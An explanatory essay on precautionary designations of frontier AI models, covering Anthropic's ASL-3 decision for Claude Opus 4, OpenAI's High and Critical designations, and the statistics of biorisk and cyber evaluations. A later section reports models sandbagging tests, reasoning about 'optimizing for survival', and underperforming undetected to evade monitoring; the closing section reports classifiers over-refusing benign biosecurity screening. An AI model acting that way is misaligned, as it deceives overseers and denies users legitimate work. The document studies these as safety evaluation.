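# Designating AI models as dangerous because the risk cannot be ruled out

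## What it means to say that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a language model called Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections that it had not used for any earlier model. It had designed them for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed these protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied them anyway because the model had done clearly better than an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests for this risk, and so it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard.

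Anthropic claimed neither that a novice could build a weapon with Claude Opus 4 nor that the model was harmless. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic firmly concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next, still stricter level of protection, and that a sibling model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not come near the danger level. The doubt therefore concerned one model and one level of ability. Anthropic also presented the step as one it might reverse. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company calling it a "precautionary and provisional action".

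### Frameworks, thresholds and designations

Most leading AI developers have published their own policies for handling models that could cause very great harm. METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry association has one that covers advanced cyber threats.

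The central element of these policies is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the company must have stronger protections. The threshold at issue for Claude Opus 4 is called CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical covers those that open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

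A designation is the formal decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision and passed it to the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. No outsider had a vote when Claude Opus 4 came out. Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying with its policy, and that a breach carried no external penalty except possible damage to its reputation.

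Designating a model as dangerous brings safeguards. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied the set it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It used classifiers, which are additional AI systems that watch a conversation and block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and offered a bounty to people who found ways around them. It also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests by mistake and set up exemptions for organisations it had vetted.

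### Four states of knowledge

For any one model and any one threshold, a company can be in four positions.

A developer may have shown, at least by its own standard of evidence, that a model lacks the capability. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the CBRN-3 threshold, and again for Claude Opus 4 and the threshold above CBRN-3.

A developer may have shown that its model has the dangerous capability, as when OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A designation made on that basis is a confirmed designation.

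A developer may test a model for a dangerous capability and get results that don't establish whether the model has it. The capability then cannot be ruled out, as was the case with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A designation made on this basis is precautionary.

The company may also not have tested at all, which the policies sometimes permit. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment only for models "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) or six months' worth of better techniques for drawing performance out of a model. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. The company then relied on the new model's similarity to the old one. Some capabilities also had no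 threshold to test against. The same policy listed cyber operations for continuing assessment but set no threshold for them.

A company cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model is untested or its tests were inconclusive. But inconclusive tests can still provide some evidence about the model, while a lack of testing provides none. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was cleared after an assessment and Claude Opus 4 was not, which is some evidence about Claude Opus 4, though well short of proof.

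### Moving the burden of proof

When a company applies safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it is following a rule that demands proof of safety. Under this rule, safeguards apply unless tests show the capability is absent, so the burden of proof falls on whoever believes the model is harmless. A company could instead apply safeguards only if tests show the capability is present, which puts the burden on whoever believes the model is dangerous. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is inconclusive, the company applies safeguards under the first rule but releases the model with ordinary protections under the second.

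A company that waits for proof of danger before designating a model as dangerous will miss the dangerous models that its tests fail to expose. If it instead designates models as dangerous until it has proof that they are safe, it will have false alarms about harmless models that its tests fail to clear. The choice of rule changes which of these mistakes the company makes without improving its tests.

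It does change what a bad test is worth to the company, though. When the burden lies on those who allege danger, a shallow test is convenient, because a test that finds nothing leaves the model unrestricted. With the burden reversed, a shallow test should get the company nowhere. Anthropic's 2025 policy spelled out what it had to show before it could leave a model under ordinary protections:

- It had to map the most likely and consequential ways in which people could misuse the model, and argue that it had not overlooked one that carried substantial risk.
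- It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score came from the model and not from a fault in the test.
- It had to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results even from a version without safety training, using tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting of the sort a realistic attacker would have. This effort to get a model's best performance goes by the name of elicitation.
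- It had to make an informal forecast of whether more training or better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of tests.

A company can fail to rule out a dangerous capability without having found anything alarming. It would fail if it had overlooked a threat, or if it hadn't tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

Under Anthropic's policy, ruling out a dangerous capability meant showing that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model. So "we cannot rule it out" means something like "we cannot show that it is unlikely". The phrase cannot have its strict logical meaning, because no finite set of tests proves that a model will never help anybody with a weapon, and a policy that required such proof would catch every model, however weak. Anthropic put no number on "unlikely",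 so two careful people could read the same results and disagree about whether the company had met the standard.

Unlike in a courtroom, the party that bears the burden of proof, the company, also decides whether it has met it. The company acknowledges this in a footnote to the policy, which refers to ruling out the risk "to our satisfaction". Reversing the burden still has some effect, because someone inside the company must write down an argument for why the model is far from the threshold, and that argument goes to the board before a release. But the wording of the rule would not prevent a company that badly wanted to clear a model from accepting its own weak argument.

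### How three policies treat an unresolved doubt

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not make the required case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic noted that there could be a substantial period in which it could not exclude the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. To stay under ordinary protections, a model had to be "sufficiently" below the threshold, so it could fail either because nobody knew how capable it was or because it was too close to the threshold. How close was too close remained a matter of judgement. A footnote allowed a model "just barely below" the threshold to keep its ordinary protections while the company limited further training.

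Anthropic's own accounts suggest both that it had to designate Claude Opus 4 as ASL-3 and that it chose to. In the announcement, Anthropic called the step proactive and wrote that its policy allowed it to deploy a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". According to the longer document, Anthropic decided after the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put its next, most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not by then found this necessary. It wanted to be ready before the need arose and to start debugging the protections early. Anthropic therefore made this choice before it could point to the new model's final results.

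By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, however, its policy required ASL-3. The policy allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, or if ASL-3 was in place and the company had ruled out the need for the level above. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was sufficiently far from the threshold, so it could release the model only under ASL-3. The timing was still voluntary, since the company could have held the model back, finished its evaluation and, if the result was reassuring, released it under the old protections.

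Whether the safeguards were precautionary or required affects when they can be removed. A company can drop a measure it adopted out of caution whenever the caution seems excessive, but it should drop a required measure only when it can make the case it could not make before. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold, which is a lower bar than concluding that the model is "sufficiently" below it.

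OpenAI's framework has no rule of this kind. The Safety Advisory Group receives the test results, which include "indicative thresholds" (scores fixed in advance that signal the model may have crossed the threshold), and makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or call for deeper research. The section on these determinations contains no instruction for cases where doubt remains after that research.

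OpenAI's framework also allows for doubt in other places. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It begins work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal determination. For the Critical level, it calls for extra protection during development even if it only forecasts that a model will reach it. But likelihood is a stricter test than doubt, because a capability with a one-in-ten chance of being present is unlikely but has not been ruled out.

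In practice, OpenAI has done more than its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), released with a coding model in February 2026, gives almost the same reasoning as Anthropic's announcement: OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but designated it High as a precaution because it could not rule this out. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic was applying a rule when it designated a model because of uncertainty, and an outsider could have held the company to that rule, whereas OpenAI is using its discretion and could decline to make such a designation next time without breaking the 2025 framework.

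Google DeepMind deals with doubt at an earlier stage. It sets an "alert threshold" ahead of each of its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The February 2025 version of its framework, in force when Claude Opus 4 appeared, already had this arrangement. In the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold allows for the time between assessments, and only indirectly for inconclusive tests. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan, which will usually centre on safeguards. If it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold instead.

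An alert is thus a reason to look harder, but it creates no presumption that the model is dangerous. For example, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber capability but not the critical level. Under a rule like Anthropic's, Google would also have had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the critical level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind routinely applies safeguards even before models reach critical levels. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for less extreme risks.

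### Precautionary designations from 2025 to 2026

In four notable announcements, developers cited doubt about a model's capabilities as their reason for taking precautions. OpenAI made its first in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. Its most serious came in August 2026, when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet them. It did not say it was "treating" Astra as Critical, as it had said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The difference could matter because the 2025 framework calls for halting development of Critical models until OpenAI has specified matching safeguards. A month later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical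 capability.

Other cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, introduced three models that the company was "treating" as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but the introduction does not state whether it did so because of evidence or doubt. OpenAI continued testing against the same thresholds after September. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has separate sections on the evaluations for Critical capability in biology and in cybersecurity.

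| Date | Model | Developer | Domain and level | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | CBRN weapons, ASL-3 | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | A precaution, without definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | "cannot rule out the possibility" |
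| August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" |

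## How tests leave the question open

Anthropic uses two kinds of test to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A rule-out test sets a score, the rule-out threshold, that any dangerous model should reach, so a model that scores below it presumably lacks the capability. A rule-in test sets a higher score, the rule-in threshold, that only a dangerous model should reach. Scores between the two thresholds support neither conclusion. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the company's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically involve trials with human participants.

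When a model scores above the threshold on a rule-out test, the company loses one reason to believe the model is safe, but it has not shown that the model is dangerous. As models improve, a company that relies mainly on such tests will therefore reach the point where it "cannot rule out" a capability before it can show that the model has it.

The evidence on Claude Opus 4 almost all concerned biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons tests of its own. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish the results.

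### The planning trial

Anthropic came closest to measuring the danger itself when it ran a trial with people. It hired outside participants and gave groups of 8 to 10 of them up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

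The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided the second average by the first to get an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70 times. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in the previous round, had an uplift of 1.53 times under an updated rubric. All the participants made critical errors, though Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group.

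For this trial, Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the uplift was 2.8 or less, and considered an uplift of 5 or more to mean significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

With the control group at 25%, the 2.8 threshold corresponds to a score of 70%. The Claude Opus 4 group scored seven points below that, in a trial where Anthropic reported averages as plus or minus 13 points. Since its policy required a model to be "sufficiently" below the threshold, Anthropic could reasonably refuse to clear a near miss. But the actual cutoff for clearing a model was then lower than 2.8, somewhere between an uplift of 1.70, which was low enough, and 2.53, which was not. Anthropic did not specify where.

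The upper bar may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not specify whether the grading scale went past 100%. If it did not, a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4, and no group could have reached the bar with any model.

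Anthropic also expressed the upper bar as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, which Ho and Berg thought the more natural definition, the group with the model would have needed 105%. They guessed that Anthropic had instead divided the difference by the score of the group with the model. By that formula, 0.8 is equivalent to scoring five times as high as the control group, and Claude Opus 4 reached 0.60. Under either definition, with this control group, reaching the bar would have required a score above the maximum of 100%, so Anthropic could use the trial to clear a model or leave the question open, but not to confirm the danger.

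### What nine people per group can show

Anthropic's account of the trial gives no margin of error for the uplift and does not define the "±". Assuming nine people in each group still allows a rough estimate of the margin. The "± 13" could be a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), a 95% margin of error for the group's average, or a standard error (the typical error of that average, about half the 95% margin).

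If the 13 is a standard deviation, the standard error of each average is 13 divided by the square root of nine, or 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control group's average and 7% of the Claude Opus 4 group's. The relative error of the ratio is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two percentages, or about 19%. Because the error in a ratio is multiplicative, the interval is calculated with logarithms. 1.96 × 0.19 is about 0.37, and *e* to the power 0.37 is about 1.44. Dividing and multiplying the uplift by 1.44 gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 3.6. The other figures in this table were calculated the same way.

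| Meaning of "±" | 95% interval for Claude Opus 4 | 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

All three intervals for Claude Opus 4 include 2.8, so the trial does not show whether the true uplift was acceptable by Anthropic's own threshold. Only the widest interval includes 5. If the "±" is a standard deviation or a 95% margin, the trial is good evidence that the model helped people write better plans, but poor evidence of how much it helped.

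Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because a small error in a small denominator changes the ratio a lot. If the people without the model had averaged 20%, the uplift would have been 3.15, and if they had averaged 30%, it would have been 2.1. Whether Claude Opus 4's uplift was above or below 2.8 therefore depended heavily on how well about nine people did with a search engine. Even if the "±" is a standard deviation, Anthropic would have needed more than a hundred people in each group, with the same scores, for the interval to stay below 2.8.

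The result for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic did clear, is only somewhat better. Its interval excludes 2.8 if the "±" is a standard deviation and includes it otherwise. Anthropic called those results initial and said it had tested an early, probably weaker version of the model. The trial alone was therefore a weak basis for clearing Claude Sonnet 4.

Later researchers ran larger trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, called earlier samples of 8 to 10 people "extremely small", and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, cautions against overstating what such samples show. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, though the 95% interval was still wide, at 2.63 to 6.87. Anthropic's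 thresholds do not apply to these results because the participants answered questions and did computer work instead of planning a weapon.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which Amazon ran with 527 non-experts, about 45 for each group in each of the four weapons domains. One group planned with only the internet, one with an unreleased model, and one first without the model and then with it. The graders did not know which plans came from people with the model. Under criteria fixed in advance, an improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans that people revised. The model gave no material uplift in biology. It gave material uplift in the radiological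 domain, but after adding protections, Amazon found that the model no longer exceeded the criteria there.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's because the model, the task and the grading were all different. Amazon got a yes or a no in each domain because it had decided beforehand what would count as a yes. But its rule requires proof of danger. An improvement had to meet several criteria at once to count, so "no material uplift" includes cases where the model helped but the evidence fell short. A company that had to prove a model safe could not rely on such a "no" unless it also showed that the trial would have detected an uplift large enough to matter.

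### The rest of the evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic relied on more than the trial. The table lists the company's main biological tests that had numerical or human baselines, with results for the model it designated and the one it cleared.

| Test | Bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
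| Long virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology quiz | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory-skill questions | Human level on all four sets | Reached on three | Close on three |

In the long virology tasks, the model uses software tools to work through a realistic, multi-step process on its own. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, above the rule-in threshold, and landed in the middle zone on the other. (Both scores allow five attempts, though Anthropic calculated them differently.) Under a strict reading of the thresholds, the 83% could have counted as a positive finding, but Anthropic wrote only that the two results increased its level of concern.

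Claude Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic correctly noted that it remained below the rule-in threshold, but these tasks clear a model only if it scores below the rule-out threshold. By Anthropic's own definition, a score in the middle zone calls for additional evaluation. The company evidently found enough reassurance in the planning trial and in Deloitte's judgement that Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* made the fair objection that a model can be weaker than Claude Opus 4 and still be dangerous, and that Anthropic had not explained which tests its conclusion depended on.

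The virology quiz had stopped being useful for clearing models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote its questions to be so specialised that expert virologists average 22.1% in their own fields. Anthropic used that score as its threshold, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it, and Anthropic had not designated that model. Anthropic therefore described the quiz as saturated. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was only 43.8%. They are right that the quiz could still be used to compare models' knowledge of virology, but, as Anthropic held, it could no longer separate models that needed ASL-3 from models that did not.

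Other results were more reassuring. Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. No model met all the requirements of SecureBio's design task in any attempt. On the laboratory-skill questions, which came from a public benchmark called LAB-Bench, Claude Opus 4 did much worse than people at interpreting figures. But Anthropic ran these questions without search or bioinformatics tools, and after testing Claude Sonnet 3.7 it had declared the benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. AI Lab Watch noticed that Anthropic did not repeat this statement for the Claude 4 models.

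Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models and also reached a mixed verdict. They saw substantially increased risk from Claude Opus 4 in certain parts of obtaining a weapon, but they also saw it make critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic's policy demanded strong evidence that the risk was absent, so it could not clear Claude Opus 4 on these results, although another company could have done so by stressing the errors and the 2.53 figure.

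### Why a low score is worth more than a high one

Ho and Berg argue that doing badly on a biological test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that doing well is "highly ambiguous". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before a test there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time because the test covers only part of what an attacker needs. Failing would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 3%, but passing would raise it only to 28%.

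The tests mostly leave out physical work. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons stress the importance of a well-equipped laboratory and of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot easily put into words. A model can do very well on written questions without supplying either. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, suggests that knowledge tests may overestimate how much a model helps with laboratory work. A model that can browse the internet may also score well by finding answers online instead of solving the problems.

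High scores are even less informative once a benchmark is saturated. If harmless models also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance of danger at 20%, where it started. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 two of the three public benchmarks that companies used most often for biological risk were largely saturated; the exception was the virology quiz. Saturation later reached cybersecurity too. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an analysis of the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports a score of about 100% on one standard set of hacking exercises and quotes Anthropic's admission that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". TheZvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, concluded that the formal tests no longer revealed much, and noted that Anthropic had relied instead on a staff survey for one threshold in AI research.

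Poor elicitation, by contrast, makes low scores less informative. If the testers use clumsy prompts or leave out a tool, so that a dangerous model would pass only 70% of the time, then a failure lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 16% instead of 3%. The effect on scores can be very large in practice. AI Lab Watch describes a set of cybersecurity tests on which Meta's model scored 5% until other researchers repeated them with better elicitation and got 100%. Google DeepMind once reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability and later, after giving the model credit for several attempts, about 0.72. AI Lab Watch acknowledges that it cherry-picked its examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Meta's model did not turn out to be dangerous, but the low scores Meta had cited as proof of this did not establish it.

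With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic took several precautions against this. It tested versions without safety training, gave the model search and biology tools, and rewrote its prompts after studying failures. It also tested snapshots from different points in training and reported all their scores to its decision-makers. Even so, the ordinary version outscored the version without safety training on one of the long virology tasks, so removing the refusals had not produced the best performance. Human trials can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models, as a more skilled user might have.

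Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or do worse than they can. The evaluation company Apollo Research saw GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperform on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. OpenAI reported that in some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed that model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. Because OpenAI had set the model up to do this, the result is evidence that it can underperform undetected, but not that it tends to.

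Deliberate underperformance lowers a model's test scores, so it casts doubt only on results that seem to rule out a risk. This matters most to a company that has to prove its models are safe, because low scores are the evidence it needs. If it cannot trust them, it will have to take the precaution of designating more models as dangerous, including some that would have been easy to clear a year or two earlier.

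### ChatGPT agent and the models before it

OpenAI's first precautionary designation, of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, did not follow a jump in test scores. The model did no better than earlier OpenAI models on a set of virology questions from SecureBio. It did better than them on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42%. On a test of tacit knowledge, it and the other models scored above the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

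AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found these results similar to those of o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 without designating it. It added that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful help to novices. AI Lab Watch considered the doubt justified, but thought it had already applied to o3.

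OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the model as an incremental improvement on predecessors that were already "on the cusp" of High. Each step might look minor, but several together could carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning is sound, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one could cross any threshold without seeing a large change. It also makes the exact date of the designation somewhat arbitrary, since the main scores do not separate ChatGPT agent from o3.

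Eight outside testers from SecureBio judged the agent to be roughly at o3's level, except on tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources. On ten questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. Ten questions is a very small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model. Partway through the testing, the agent began answering after a single short step of reasoning, and it scored lower than o3 on two of the test sets. These low scores probably reflect a fault in the product more than a lack of knowledge.

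OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But the High threshold concerns novices, and the experts were less definite about them. They said an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and thousands of dollars. They thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, but no test in the system card measured how far such a person would get.

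### GPT-5.3-Codex and early-warning scores

OpenAI used a more explicit procedure for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by the routes its High threshold covers, and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced, usable security flaws, automating an attack end to end, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid detection. It then chose a test for each skill and set an early-warning score for each test, called a "canary threshold". OpenAI described success on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability.

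If each of the skills is necessary, a model that fails any of the tests is not High. OpenAI had cleared earlier models partly by this reasoning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability this way and designated the model High. It did not need evidence that the model could carry out a severe attack. Early-warning scores can lead to a designation even though everyone involved agrees that they do not establish the capability.

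GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on only one of three tests. The two models performed equally well on professional-level hacking puzzles, and OpenAI had cleared the older model because it lacked the necessary consistency. On the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The new model did clearly better in simulated networks, where it had to plan and complete a whole attack. It solved 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor. But one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass, and the networks had no active defenders to interrupt an attack.

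Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, found less of an advance. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex long, multistage attack scenarios, and the model completed none of them. The model often started plausibly, then lost track of the task or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. On short tasks, it scored 86% in network security, 72% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% in evading detection, compared with 68%, 75% and 52% for GPT-5.2-Codex. In its *Model Evaluation*, Irregular judges the new model "materially similar" to its predecessors and describes the High designation as a "conservative deployment posture" that early-warning scores may trigger.

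If High capability requires long attacks of this kind, Irregular's result was a reason to clear the model, but OpenAI had grounds for not doing so. Its definition of High can be met in either of two ways, and a model that automatically finds and exploits important flaws would qualify even if it failed long scenarios because it could not run a whole operation. Elicitation was also imperfect, since the model often gave up or asked for hints against instructions and Irregular had to restart it. Still, the outside evidence made a false alarm more likely than OpenAI's own scores suggested. OpenAI published Irregular's figures in its system card and designated the model anyway, which is consistent with a decision to act on doubt.

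### Weak evidence and a justified precaution

Ho and Berg published the fullest outside assessment of the biological tests three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. They examined what eight AI companies had published and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They still concluded that Anthropic had been "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

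The two conclusions are compatible because the evidence was weak due to uninformative tests rather than negative results. Most of the tests provided little evidence either way, but what they did show made the danger plausible. The public benchmarks were mostly saturated, and companies described their private tests too briefly for outsiders to know what the scores measured. Anthropic had published the most, with ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had reported four for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and as far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies had released no such results. Outsiders could not tell how o4-mini, broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

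Ho and Berg also accepted the sceptics' point that written tests miss hands-on skill and access to equipment, but doubted that this was enough to dismiss the risk. Expert virologists did not seem to treat hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. Anthropic has a little evidence on hands-on skill from a laboratory pilot in 2024. It saw no uplift from its model, but the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well. The pilot had eight participants and used fairly basic procedures, so it is only weak evidence for either side.

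Their verdict is persuasive as a judgement about whether the risk could be ruled out, which was the question under Anthropic's policy. It does not include an estimate of how likely the danger was. One reader might put the chance at one in a hundred and another at one in three, and both could agree that the tests had failed to rule it out.

Physical trials would address the sceptics' objections more directly, but Ho and Berg expected that even these might be inconclusive. Researchers could overestimate the danger if they gave novices too simple a task or supplied equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. They could underestimate it, because a study may be short and its volunteers have less reason to persist than someone determined to build a weapon.

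## When acting on an unproven risk is worth the cost

When tests can't rule out that a model is dangerous, its developer must still choose between releasing it with stronger safeguards, releasing it without them, and holding it back. Safeguards have drawbacks, and some of the largest affect users who have no say in the decision. Without those drawbacks, the developer could apply safeguards to every model regardless of the evidence.

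### What safeguards cost

The classifiers behind ASL-3 are language models, so they take computing power to run. Anthropic described the extra load for Claude Opus 4 only as "moderate", but it has published figures for earlier and later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a research version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later design that would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. During a month of use on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this design refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Most of the saving comes from running a check that needs very little computation on every conversation and using the more demanding classifier only on suspicious ones.

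These averages can hide a heavy burden on specialists, because few users ask about viruses or toxins. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused when researchers asked them to screen biological sequences for hazards, which is itself a safety check. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. The two models refused similar shares of the toxin sequences, 82.8% and 76.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore disrupted the screening of benign sequences far more often without being clearly more careful about toxins.

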